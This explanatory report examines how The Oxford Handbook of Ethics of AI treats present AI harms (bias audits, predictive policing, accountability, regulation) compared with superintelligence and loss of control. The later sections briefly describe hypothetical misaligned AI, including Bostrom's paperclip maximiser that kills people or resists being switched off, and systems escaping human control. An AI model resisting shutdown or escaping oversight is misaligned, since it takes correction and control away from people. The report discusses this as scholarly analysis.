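# The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI and the Concerns of AI Safety

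## The handbook, its editors and the two research communities

*The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* is a collection of 44 essays on the moral and legal questions that artificial intelligence raises. Oxford University Press published it on 9 July 2020, at nearly 900 pages, and catalogues it under law. Its editors are the legal scholars Markus Dubber, of the University of Toronto, and Frank Pasquale, then at the University of Maryland, and the Toronto neurosurgeon Sunit Das. Most of the essays are about systems that were in use at the time or soon would be, such as software that screens job applicants, informs bail decisions or sorts migrants.

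Other researchers worry more about machines so capable that people could no longer control them. This report examines how much of The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI, a standard reference work, deals with that possibility and what its contributors think of it. The answer is relevant to a long-running dispute between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study its possible catastrophes, two groups that have mostly worked separately.

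### The terms

The AI ethics research community mainly studies the harms and injustices of AI systems in use, such as bias, surveillance and decisions nobody answers for. These are near-term harms, which come from systems that exist or that someone is about to deploy. The proposed remedies often involve accountability and governance. Accountability means arrangements that make those who build or use a system answer for what it does, through records, review and consequences. Governance is broader and includes the laws, standards, professional norms and institutions that steer how people build and use AI.

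The AI safety community works mainly on preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, including loss of human control. Some authors define AI safety more broadly, so that a discriminatory hiring tool would also count as unsafe. Much of the community's technical work is on alignment (usually called "value alignment" in older texts), which means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that its designers or society intend. Training may instil a goal that only resembles the intended one. For example, a hiring program that learns to pick people like a firm's past recruits will also reproduce any prejudice in how they were chosen. People can in principle notice and fix this, but safety researchers fear a system capable enough to prevent the fix.

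Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema article sceptical of AI-caused extinction, uses a slightly lower threshold, AI "generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task". A University of Oxford project page describes a related idea, the technological singularity, as a point beyond which nobody could predict or control where AI takes the world. The page also reports the complaint that such worries distract from ethical problems "already upon us". The fuller version of this argument is that attention to existential risk draws resources and concern away from near-term harms.

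An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a world in which people survived but could never again govern themselves would qualify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002, according to Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), an essay hostile to the idea. The idea appeared in newspapers well before the handbook was published. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* describes a 2014 warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, who held that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it and its long-term impact on whether it can be controlled at all. So anyone planning a handbook in 2017 had very probably come across the worry. But the one-sentence statement in which hundreds of prominent people placed AI extinction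 risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war dates from 2023, and it would be unfair to judge a 2020 book by the debate that followed it.

The handbook's title does not settle which community it belongs to, because "ethics of AI" can evidently cover both sets of concerns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* has sections on privacy, bias and employment, and one on a future superintelligence leading to a singularity. People do not always fit into one community either. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* that AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that works on the harms of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously, though they object to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence gets.

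### From a lecture series to a handbook

The book began when Dubber, at his daughter's choir performance, ran into Ajay Agrawal, a management professor who had founded a Toronto programme for young technology companies. Dubber was then invited to the programme's events. Dubber told this story to Sorensen (2017) for the University of Toronto article *'The conscience of AI'*. He thought computer scientists wanted to talk about ethics but often lacked a framework for it. As director of the university's Centre for Ethics, he put on a talk by the Cornell computer scientist Joe Halpern called "Ethics of AI in Context". About 80 people came, more than double the usual audience, and by late October 2017 the talk had grown into a continuing series of five talks. The speakers included Das and the philosopher Mark Kingwell, who later wrote the handbook's chapter on whether sentient AIs are persons.

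*Editors' Preface* (Dubber, Pasquale and Das, 2019) dates the idea for the book to the same months, in late 2017, and gives the working title as *Handbook of Ethics of AI in Context*. The editors had dropped the last two words by the time they wrote to possible contributors in the summer of 2018. A workshop followed in March 2019, the editors dated their preface August 2019, and the book came out in July 2020, so most of the text presumably reflects the state of AI in 2019 or earlier.

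The words "in context" were dropped, but the editors kept the approach. In the published version of their *Editors' Preface*, Dubber, Pasquale and Das (2020) call it contextual in four senses. They set ethical analysis beside other ways of judging AI, including law, regulation, philosophy and policy. They consider AI together with related technology such as machine learning, big data and robotics. They want the discussion to include the humanities, the social sciences and the professions as well as computer science. And they invite criticism of everyone in what they call the "artificial intelligence complex", from engineers and venture capitalists to officials and the general public.

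This approach probably tilts a book towards near-term harms, whatever its editors think of the long term. Authors who start from the settings in which people make and use AI will tend to write about hospitals, courts and border posts. Arguments about loss of control usually start more abstractly, from what a very capable system would do in pursuit of almost any goal. The four senses don't exclude that subject, though, and the fourth would cover a critical look at companies trying to build superintelligence.

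*The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020) has five parts. The chapter numbers below come from its contents list, and the subjects come from the editors' preface.

| Part | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| I. Introduction and Overview | 1–3 | What AI is; how its ethics relates to data ethics, robot ethics and similar fields |
| II. Frameworks and Modes | 4–7 | Ethics beside law, policy and regulation; who should write and enforce norms |
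| III. Concepts and Issues | 8–21 | Bias, privacy, the future of work, prediction and judgement, the ethical status of machines |
| IV. Perspectives and Approaches | 22–34 | Views from academic disciplines, countries and regions |
| V. Cases and Applications | 35–44 | Health care, law, immigration, education, transport, the military, the workplace, smart cities |

The editors mention neither catastrophe nor human control over AI in their outline of these parts, and the words "safety" and "risk" do not occur anywhere in the preface. A focus on existing machines does not explain the omission, since the editors describe their conception of AI as "inclusive and flexible" and extend it from limits on particular uses of machine learning to the possible status of AI "as a form of consciousness with attendant rights and duties". A description of the volume on the site of Skillsoft, a corporate e-learning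 company, listed under Pasquale, Dubber and Das (2021), extends the term to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The speculation in the preface is about what people might owe to a machine, and none of it concerns what a machine might do to people. Similarly, two chapter titles are about whether AI could hold moral rights or be a person, but none contains "superintelligence", "alignment" or "existential risk", and the only title with the word "risk" is about jobs.

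A preface is weak evidence of what a book covers, because editors use it to give examples and may not mention every subject. The handbook's index has entries for the control problem and existential risk, but each takes up one line, while accountability has twenty sub-entries.

### The companion bibliography

Students and research assistants at the Centre for Ethics also compiled a free online annotated bibliography for the book. At the launch, it had more than 800 sources on 44 subjects, which Dubber described as "ranging from smart cities to the singularity to European AI policy" (Zulak, 2020, *Centre for Ethics's Markus Dubber launches the 'Oxford Handbook'*). Students and faculty kept adding to it, and by June 2022 the version on C4eJournal, the centre's online journal, had more than 900 sources. The journal arranges them by chapter, alongside drafts of some chapters and recorded talks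 by nine contributors.

The bibliography for the first chapter, in C4eJournal's *Part I Introduction Overview*, includes work from the AI safety side. It lists Murray Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity*, a 2015 book on scenarios in which AI or enhanced biological intelligence overtakes humans. It also lists a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, whose contributing institutions include Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield to require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators licensed by governments. The other side of the dispute is represented by Tim O'Reilly's *WTF*. According to the compilers' summary, O'Reilly holds that people worry about "futuristic hypotheticals" when the pressing problem is market incentives. But students and faculty compiled the bibliography,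 and some of these entries postdate the book, so it is weak evidence of what the editors wanted in the chapters.

### What Dubber has said

Dubber studied philosophy at Harvard and law at Stanford and directed a criminal law centre in Buffalo before moving to Toronto in 2009, according to Duncker & Humblot's *Markus D. Dubber*. His recorded remarks on AI are mostly about who should exercise judgement. In 2017 he told Sorensen that most rules for AI would be out of date long before they took force and would probably fit real problems badly. He preferred professional ethics, with the builders and users of AI judging for themselves as they work. He found this "very disquieting in some ways" because people can then rely only on their own efforts to act rightly.

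This is a reasonable position for a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnostic program. It is harder to see how it would work for a danger that affects everyone at once and that no single professional can correct afterwards, and Dubber did not discuss that case in the interview. He did say that AI might replace a human with something that thinks like one, "or potentially even better than humans", but he gave this as the reason philosophers find the subject interesting and did not call it a danger.

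His programme a year later dealt with more practical issues. *U of T's Centre for Ethics speeds ahead*, in U of T News, describes a hurriedly arranged event on the human rights problems of using AI in Canada's immigration and refugee system, and another planned for the following week on predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime. Petra Molnar, who gave the immigration talk, wrote the handbook's chapter on migration management. By then the centre had added three research fellowships and a graduate course on AI and ethics. Dubber said the centre wanted to help people understand the questions and did not propose to supply answers.

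At the launch in 2020, Dubber was more ambitious. He told Zulak that he liked Oxford handbooks for "the opportunity to define the canon of the field and also shape it", and for the chance to include scholars whom nobody had thought of as central. This is one remark in a university's own news coverage, and the book may not have had the effect he hoped for. But if a handbook can do what he described, later readers will judge whether a subject is part of the field by how much space the handbook gives it, which is a good reason to measure how much of this one is about AI safety.

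Statements by Dubber on superintelligence or human extinction are hard to find, and there may be none. Several contributors to the handbook have views on these matters, but an editor can commission an essay without endorsing it, so their views don't show what his are.

### What Pasquale has said

Pasquale has said more, and he puts far more faith in rules. He served on the academic council of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, according to a bookseller's page for *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. In the year the handbook appeared, he published a book proposing four laws for the people who build robots. In an excerpt from it, *The New Laws of Robotics*, he complains about politicians who lament that regulators cannot keep up with technology. Their claim is close to what Dubber had said about rules in 2017, although Pasquale was not answering him.

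Pasquale's fourth law requires every AI system to indicate who made, controls and owns it. He calls the notion of "out of control" robots nebulous, but allows that such accidents may be unavoidable, and he thinks that projects to create such robots could be "just as dangerous as unregulated bioengineering of viruses". He would require their creators to build in limits on how the code may change, and would hold some person or organisation responsible for whatever happens. He went further in an interview with Lawrence Joseph for the magazine *Commonweal*, saying that in his vision of the future "we never get truly autonomous AI", because a responsible person could check any action a system took.

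This is a concern with control, but Pasquale reaches it through responsibility. He says little about the technical problem that occupies AI safety researchers, which is how to oversee a system more capable than its overseer. He comes closest to existential risk when he discusses military robots. He told Joseph that escalating investment in them can end only in "the chaos of slaughter, or a frozen order guaranteed by mechanical intimidation". A frozen order, if it lasted, would meet the second half of the definition above.

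By 2023 Pasquale sounded more worried about machines that people cannot stop. In *Human vs Artificial*, Alloatti (2023) asked him whether something like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, might really happen. He called it "an actual option" and expected the emphasis on speed to produce more out-of-control AI. His examples were fairly ordinary machines. One was a trading program that lost a firm about $450 million because nobody could stop it fast enough. Another was the robot dog, and he proposed that anyone within three feet of one should be able to turn it off at once.

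## The handbook's main case: present harms, accountability and governance

Pasquale's out-of-control machines were already in use, and most of the handbook's contributors also write about existing systems. The strongest form of their position is that AI already affects who has power and who gets hurt. Software helps decide who gets a job or a loan and whom the police visit, and its mistakes tend to harm people who already had little power. These people can be identified and can describe what happened to them. Courts, legislatures and regulators could act on their behalf now, without first agreeing on what machines may one day be able to do.

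A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and the site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". The Israeli authorities arrested him before anyone had checked the original. Timnit Gebru (2019), a computer scientist who later became a prominent critic of the AI safety community, describes the case in *Race and Gender*, the preprint of her handbook chapter. She blames software that worked best for languages such as English and French, and officials who trusted it too readily. But she thinks the consequences were so grave because Palestinians were already more likely than others to be under surveillance.

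### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known evidence in Gebru's chapter comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru 2018), which tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The police usually want such systems for a different task, recognising who somebody is.

The researchers first looked at two existing collections of test photographs and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of the first, so a program could do badly on them and still earn a high overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin colours and their high proportions of women in parliament.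 A dermatologist settled each person's place on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types, and the researchers counted the first three as lighter and the rest as darker. They ran the test in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
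| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(Gebru's chapter gives the highest rate as 35.5%, slightly above the audit's own figure.)

Overall, the three programs were right between 87.9% and 93.7% of the time. The problem appears only when the results are broken down by sex and skin type together. Gebru compares this to a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, where the judges reasoned that a company hiring both women and Black people could not be discriminating against Black women. But the company hired women as secretaries, a job it closed to Black people, and gave its factory jobs to men.

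Photo quality is probably not the main cause of the result, although the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and included many people of both skin groups. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no mistakes on anyone else. Skin colour may not be the whole cause either, and the researchers suggest that the training data may have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender.

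These figures describe products from 2017. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit, and that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that publicly naming companies can get them to fix a fault, at least when it is easy to measure and embarrassing to leave alone.

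Later audits still found gaps, though they tested different things. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a 2019 evaluation by the US standards agency NIST found that false positive rates in face recognition differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) reports disparities of nearly 3% for Microsoft and nearly 10% for Face++ on one set of photographs of cricketers, and ranks DeepFace as the best of the open-source programs it tested. Yet in *My Kind of Woman* (2024), which also sorted faces by attractiveness, DeepFace got the gender wrong for 85.86% of the Black women in the "unattractive" category. A program's error rate evidently depends heavily on which faces the tester picks, so it would be unwise to quote any of these numbers as a general measure of bias in facial analysis.

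### Predictive policing

Unequal error rates are fairly easy to find once someone looks, but it is harder to notice when a system helps create the data that seem to prove it right. Gebru's example is predictive policing.

Survey data suggest that people in different areas of Oakland, California, use drugs at roughly similar rates, but police records of drug use are concentrated in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed that PredPol, a popular forecasting program, would mark those neighbourhoods as hotspots. Police would then send more officers there and make more arrests than in places with fewer patrols. Those arrests would seem to confirm the forecast and would also go into the data for the next one, leading police to send still more officers to the same streets.

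Drug use suits this demonstration because the survey measures it independently of the police. The loop may well be weaker for crimes such as burglary, which victims often report. But Gebru finds the same loop in hiring programs trained on a firm's past recruits, since the people they favour supply the next round of training data. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that had marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

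### What accountability requires

To break a loop like this, somebody has to discover it and have the power to intervene. That is a matter of accountability. In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2020) finds that people use the word to mean several different things. A program that scores loan applicants can illustrate them.

The simplest form of accountability is record-keeping. The lender keeps a faithful account of what the program did, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. Review and oversight require an authority that reads those records and can impose consequences based on them. Responsibility connects a bad outcome to a person or organisation that caused it, was at fault or had a duty to prevent it. Kroll argues that the program itself can never be responsible, because only a moral agent can bear responsibility. The last form is fidelity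 to agreed norms. Even if the program follows its rules perfectly, society still has to judge whether they are the right rules for distributing credit.

A system can have one of these without the others. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself shortly after launch, at a direct cost of about $370 million. The record was good enough for investigators to trace the failure to a number too large for the format the software used. But programmers, designers, testers and managers could each have caught the problem, and nobody held any one of them directly responsible.

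Kroll uses a computerised lottery to explain why publishing a system's code is not enough. The lottery has a simple rule, that every entry should have the same chance of winning. But the program relies on random numbers that by design nobody can reproduce, so an inspector who reruns it will get a different winner and will not learn whether the original draw was fair. An operator who secretly knew the numbers in advance would leave the same traces as an honest one. The operator could also easily run the draw a million times and announce a run that a friend won.

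Kroll says the operator has to show that the draw treated every entry equally and that nobody added illegitimate ones. He calls this difficult but feasible and does not set out a procedure. A procedure from standard cryptography uses a hash function, H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can practically find other data with the same fingerprint.

1. The operator numbers the *n* entries from 0 to *n* − 1, picks a secret random number *r*, and publishes the fingerprint H(list, *r*).
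2. An independent party then produces a public random number *b*, for example by rolling dice in front of witnesses.
3. The winner is the entry whose number equals the remainder when H(*r*, *b*) is divided by *n*.
4. The operator reveals the list and *r*, and anyone can recompute both the fingerprint and the winner.

If the operator changes the list after the first step, the fingerprint no longer matches. Repeating the draw can't change the result, because *r* and *b* permit only one, and the operator had to choose *r* before anyone knew *b*. An operator who dislikes the result might still refuse to reveal *r*, so the rules must count silence as a violation. The original list might also contain invented entrants, so a separate record must tie each entry to a real ticket.

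Even then, somebody needs the power to cancel a rigged draw and punish the operator. The lottery is also an easy case, because everyone agrees on what a fair one looks like, while people disagree about what makes a lending or bail decision fair. Kroll answers that they may still agree on who should review disputed cases and how. That seems right, although it moves some of the disagreement to the choice of reviewer. He also admits that putting these tools into practice remains an open research problem.

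### Human rights in place of voluntary codes

Kroll's overseer needs real authority, but in 2019 few AI companies answered to an overseer who had it. Many had published codes of ethics, which critics dismissed as ethics washing, meaning that companies adopt ethical principles for show in place of enforceable rules. In *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019) agree with the critics. They object that each company picks its own principles, that the codes offer little help when two principles conflict, and that nobody outside the company can enforce them.

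Gebru gives the example of Amazon, which announced a joint grant with the US National Science Foundation for research on fairness while it was selling facial analysis tools to the police. Shortly before the announcement, Amazon's leadership had published blog posts attacking the work of two Black women who had found bias in those tools. In a letter, 78 scientists later called on the company to stop the sales.

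Yeung and colleagues would replace the codes with international human rights law, which many countries already recognise and which has a method for handling conflicts. For example, the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state restrict free expression, but only through law, for a listed purpose such as protecting other people's rights, and no further than necessary. Courts have applied this test in many cases, so a developer weighing privacy against free expression can look up how judges did it.

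Their proposal has four principles, which would work together in, for example, a face recognition system for city streets. The developers would first consult the people likely to pass the cameras and would redesign the system if it posed a high risk to their rights. They would test the system and its training data throughout the system's life. An independent regulator would have legal powers to investigate and punish. The system would keep logs, and the developers would record the main design decisions, so that outside experts could retrace what happened.

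The third principle follows the "safety case" approach that regulators use for offshore oil drilling. An operator must identify every major hazard, explain how it will control each one and persuade the regulator that the plan is good enough. Operators also have a general duty of care, so one that fills in all the forms but misses an obvious danger is still in breach. Yeung and colleagues would let the regulator require a licence before anyone switches on the riskiest AI systems.

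The proposal's main attraction is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under a voluntary code, an injured person has to show that something went wrong inside a system they cannot see. But the chapter acknowledges that the safety case has critics. One worry is confirmation bias, since an operator who sets out to prove that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is.

Yeung and colleagues also acknowledge that human rights do not cover everything people care about in AI. They expect that engineers could turn privacy or non-discrimination into software requirements, but that doing the same for freedom of expression and conscience would be "fiendishly difficult". They add that the methods of 2019 could not prove mathematically that a machine-learning system meets its specification (formal verification).

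### Why companies do not restrain themselves

Self-regulation has occasionally worked. Yeung and colleagues cite American nuclear operators, who formed a "community of shared fate" after the Three Mile Island accident. Tom Slee (2019), who works for the software company SAP, explains in *The Incompatible Incentives of Private Sector AI* why he does not expect self-regulation to work for technology platforms.

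Slee starts with the people an algorithm sorts. They will change how they present themselves if this is easy, if it affects the algorithm's output and if the result matters to them. The algorithm then becomes less accurate, because people no longer behave like those in its training data. To protect it, the company adds rules about acceptable behaviour, which he calls guardrails. The algorithm now rewards conduct that the guardrails forbid, and the company can profit from that conduct until it becomes embarrassing.

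YouTube followed roughly this course. Producers of children's videos learned which videos its recommendation system promoted and made at least 17 million versions of one nursery rhyme. Some of the videos were bizarre or disturbing. After a critical essay spread widely, YouTube removed channels, citing its community guidelines. The owner of one said he had done "whatever it took to please the algorithm". Similarly, Airbnb claimed to be a community of people sharing their own homes but did nothing to stop hosts from running many listings. It expelled about a thousand hosts in New York when the city threatened to restrict its business.

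Greater accuracy does not solve this problem and could make it worse, because people have more reason to game a system that more institutions rely on. Slee therefore wants action from outside the companies. He suggests revisiting Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from much liability for what users post, and using competition rules against companies that own essential infrastructure and also compete on it.

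His argument is strongest for social media and online marketplaces, which supply most of his cases. A patient has less opportunity to game a program that reads X-rays. He also admits that Wikipedia has largely escaped the pattern and is unsure why, though its non-profit status may matter. But the mechanism extends beyond business. Some families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, felt they had to avoid support services because contact with them could raise a score used to predict child abuse.

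### Disagreements among the contributors

Gebru, Slee, and Yeung and colleagues all distrust companies that set their own standards, but contributors differ on how far better engineering can help. Chelsea Barabas argues in *Beyond Bias*, a chapter on criminal law, that technical fixes for fairness miss the injustice. Matthew Le Bui and Safiya Noble argue the same, and think the field lacks a moral framework of justice.

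Gebru's discussion of gender recognition shows what purely technical fixes can miss, although her own audit prompted several. Software that sorts everyone into male and female can misgender transgender people or expose them in public, and closing the gaps in the table above would not change that. Similarly, even if a bail score were equally accurate for every group, people could reasonably object to courts jailing anyone because of a forecast.

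This view is closer to that of Yeung and colleagues than it first appears, since they would also stop a system whose threat to human rights was out of proportion to its benefits. The remaining dispute is about who defines the problem. In a safety case, the developer writes the first list of hazards and others respond to it. Gebru thinks ethical AI begins with who gets to take part in decisions, and she asks what tools people wrongly accused of crimes would have built for the courts.

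Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt see a role for professional norms, which is closer to Dubber's preference for professional judgement than to an enforceable regime. Professional norms and enforceable rules can support each other. A profession could teach many of the measures that Kroll recommends, such as expert review and requiring more than one person to approve a change, and a regulator depends on engineers who keep honest records. On their own, though, professional norms look weak against the incentives that Slee describes, because most software engineers, unlike doctors, have no licence to lose if they break the rules.

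Slee points out that strict regulation might also entrench the platforms it was meant to control, because standards that require expertise and investment can keep smaller firms out of a market. Yeung and colleagues partly answer this objection by proposing lighter duties for low-risk systems.

### European policy since the handbook

The handbook's chapter on European policy, by Andrea Renda, is about a framework for "trustworthy AI", a phrase an EU expert group had used for its 2019 ethics guidelines. Yeung and colleagues noted that those guidelines were based on human rights but were entirely voluntary, with no outside enforcement.

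The EU went further in 2024, when it adopted the AI Act, a binding law with stricter duties for riskier systems, but much of it has yet to take effect. AIhub, a website about AI research, describes a "regulatory retreat" in which the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend the Act, has pushed meaningful enforcement back to 2027–2028. The EU has also withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim compensation.

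## What the handbook says about superintelligence, existential risk and alignment

Only a small part of the handbook is about machines that people might fail to control. As a rough measure, the table lists the pages that the handbook's online index gives for superintelligence, existential risk, the singularity hypothesis, the control problem, value alignment and *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of such machines. The control problem is how to keep control of an AI system more capable than the people in charge of it. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

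| Pages | Index entry | Subject of the chapter | Number of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36–37 | Singularity hypothesis | Concepts and risks in AI ethics | 2 |
| 71–72 | Superintelligence | Human relationships with AI | 2 |
| 125 | Superintelligence | Codes and standards | 1 |
| 309 | Superintelligence, control problem | The singularity and brain enhancement | 1 |
| 426 | Value alignment | Computer science | 1 |
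| 487–491 | Superintelligence, existential risk | Economics | 5 |
| 560 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Anthropology | 1 |
| Total | | | 13 |

The book's text runs from page 3 to at least page 839, or about 837 pages, and 13 pages are 1.6% of it. Counting the whole chapter on the singularity and brain enhancement (pages 307–324 in the contents list of *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*) would add 17 pages, since page 309 is already included. The total would then be 30 pages, or 3.6%. For comparison, Gebru's chapter on race and gender takes up at least 16 pages.

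Counting pages from the index gives only a rough measure. A page counts in full even if it has only a paragraph on the subject, as page 426 does. The online copy also lacks some entries, such as "artificial general intelligence", to which "AGI" is cross-referenced. And the index omits two relevant passages, on pages 6 and 16, in the opening chapter by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. Adding them brings the lower count to 15 pages, or 1.8%. The index may omit other passages, but it would have to omit a great many for this to be a major subject of the book.

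### Korinek on the race towards superintelligence

The only sustained discussion of these topics is in the chapter on economics, *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Korinek, 2020), which considers what society should do when the market rewards things that most people think wrong. More than a quarter of the chapter is about superintelligence. Its abstract mentions bias, manipulation and the loss of human autonomy but not superintelligence, so a reader choosing chapters by their abstracts would not know the discussion was there.

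The year before, Korinek (2019) had released an expanded version, under the same title, as a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Its abstract has an extra sentence on whether to build AI that surpasses humans in general intelligence and how to ensure that humanity is not left behind. The working paper also has several headings that the handbook chapter lacks, such as one on the professional biases of economists and ethicists. But all four headings on superintelligence are in both versions, so the chapter evidently kept this part, though perhaps not word for word.

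In the working paper, Korinek calls this part speculation. The AI systems of 2019 did well only in narrow domains such as chess or reading X-rays, but their abilities were getting broader every year. He thinks machines will eventually surpass human general intelligence unless progress stops. He notes that sceptics expect this never to happen, but argues that the consequences would be so large that it is prudent to think about them anyway.

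One of Korinek's worries is that people could become unable to earn a living, even if machines do nothing hostile. If a machine can do a job at a cost of *c*, an employer will not pay a person more than *c* to do it. A person needs at least *s* to stay alive, so if *c* falls below *s* for every job, no employer will pay a person enough to live on. He compares the workers to oxen, which farmers stopped using for ploughing once the animals cost more to keep than their work was worth.

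The market would then direct land, energy and materials to machines wherever people and machines competed for them. Korinek expects that everyone except the wealthiest would return to the conditions Thomas Malthus described before the Industrial Revolution, when scarcity held the population down. He strongly favours keeping humanity alive, and he thinks redistribution could do it fairly cheaply because superintelligence might produce enormous growth.

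That is true of the cost, but somebody would still have to make the owners of the machines share. In a footnote, Korinek gives a reason to doubt that they would, an "economic AI control problem" in which workers who lose income to AI gradually lose control over resources to its owners. This could happen long before superintelligence, so people might have to win redistribution through politics after losing much of their economic power.

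Korinek's other worry is existential risk, which he treats as an externality, a harm that falls on people outside a transaction, as pollution does. A researcher who might create the most powerful AI system ever built can expect fame, power and money if it works, but everyone suffers if it goes wrong. The researcher may therefore take a risk that humanity as a whole would refuse, and may also be overconfident about controlling the system.

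He adds that the danger accumulates if hundreds of teams each take a small risk. If *n* teams each have an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With illustrative figures of 300 teams and a one-in-a-thousand risk each, that chance is about 26%. The teams' risks would not be independent, since they would share methods and mistakes, but the danger would still accumulate.

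Competition makes this worse. The first team to build human-level general AI may gain a lasting advantage, so every team has a reason to hurry and neglect safety. Korinek also expects militaries to sponsor the race and secrecy to keep the public from objecting in time.

Economists' standard remedies for externalities are for governments to limit the harmful activity, tax it or issue tradable permits. Korinek describes these earlier in the working paper but does not say which would suit superintelligence. A limit or a licence looks more promising than anything that relies on payment afterwards, since nobody could collect damages if humanity were extinct. He proposes a large public effort that includes everyone with a stake, so that no single company or research team decides, but he does not say who would run it or what it could forbid. Because the chapter is about steering progress, it is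 a pity that it develops the remedy much less than the diagnosis.

### Alignment in one paragraph

The handbook's indexed passage on value alignment is in the computer science chapter. Kuipers (2020), in *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, describes alignment as the problem of defining utility functions that lead a machine to decisions like those humans make. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the machine picks the action with the highest expected utility. If the designers leave out something people care about, the machine will sacrifice it whenever doing so raises the expected utility.

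Kuipers mentions one proposed solution, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine is given a reward and learns how to behave to obtain it. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour to infer what reward they seem to be pursuing. In the cooperative version, the robot tries to maximise the human's utility function while taking into account that its knowledge of that function is incomplete.

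The uncertainty helps because it gives a robot a reason to ask before acting, which a robot certain of its instructions would not have. Suppose a gardening robot estimates a 90% chance that its owner wants the hedge cut, which would be worth 10, and a 10% chance that the owner is protecting a nest in it, in which case cutting would be worth −200. Cutting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. If asking reduces the value by 1 and the robot cuts only after a yes, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so the robot asks.

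Kuipers says this approach is meant to prevent a robot, "however powerful", from causing a catastrophe by optimising a badly chosen function. That is a central concern of AI safety, and he states it clearly but briefly. The rest of his chapter is about self-driving cars, companies that collect personal data, and fairness in the economy.

### Passing mentions

The index entries for the other passages show little more than their subjects. Thomas Powers and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia have two pages on the singularity hypothesis, within a discussion of AI's risks. The index also lists I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, two early writers on the idea, for those pages. Judith Donath brings up superintelligence in connection with sentience, near the end of a chapter on how people relate to artificial entities. Paula Boddington mentions it on the first page of her chapter on codes and standards.

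Cody Turner and Susan Schneider mention the control problem on the third page of their chapter, but judging by the index, the chapter is mostly about brain enhancement and whether someone who merged with AI would remain the same person. The smaller page count is therefore probably fairer. Even that count includes the page in the anthropology chapter, where Bostrom's book appears in a section about the concept of intelligence.

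### Bryson's objections

The two passages missing from the index matter because they are hostile. In a footnote to *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which introduces the volume, Bryson (2020) calls Bostrom's best-known thought experiment "underinformed". Bostrom imagines a superintelligent system with the sole goal of making paperclips, which might kill everyone to use the iron in their bodies or to avoid being switched off. Bryson answers with basic systems engineering, arguing that AI exists only because people design it, and that they decide what information goes in, what comes out and where the computation runs. She adds that they can and should also give it security to match its physical powers.

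This is a good description of what careful builders would do. But she says herself that developers do not always follow good practice, and Korinek's argument gives reasons to expect carelessness from people in a race. She also assumes the point in dispute, that ordinary security would hold against a system more capable than its designers.

Her more general view of intelligence is also an argument against superintelligence. She treats intelligence as physical computation, which always takes time, space and energy, so nobody can think of everything. Much of AI's recent progress came from mining what people had already discovered, and she expected improvement of that kind to level off. But machines can also improve in other ways, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. She also argues that intelligence alone does not make a machine want status or dominance,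 because humans got those motives by evolving as social animals.

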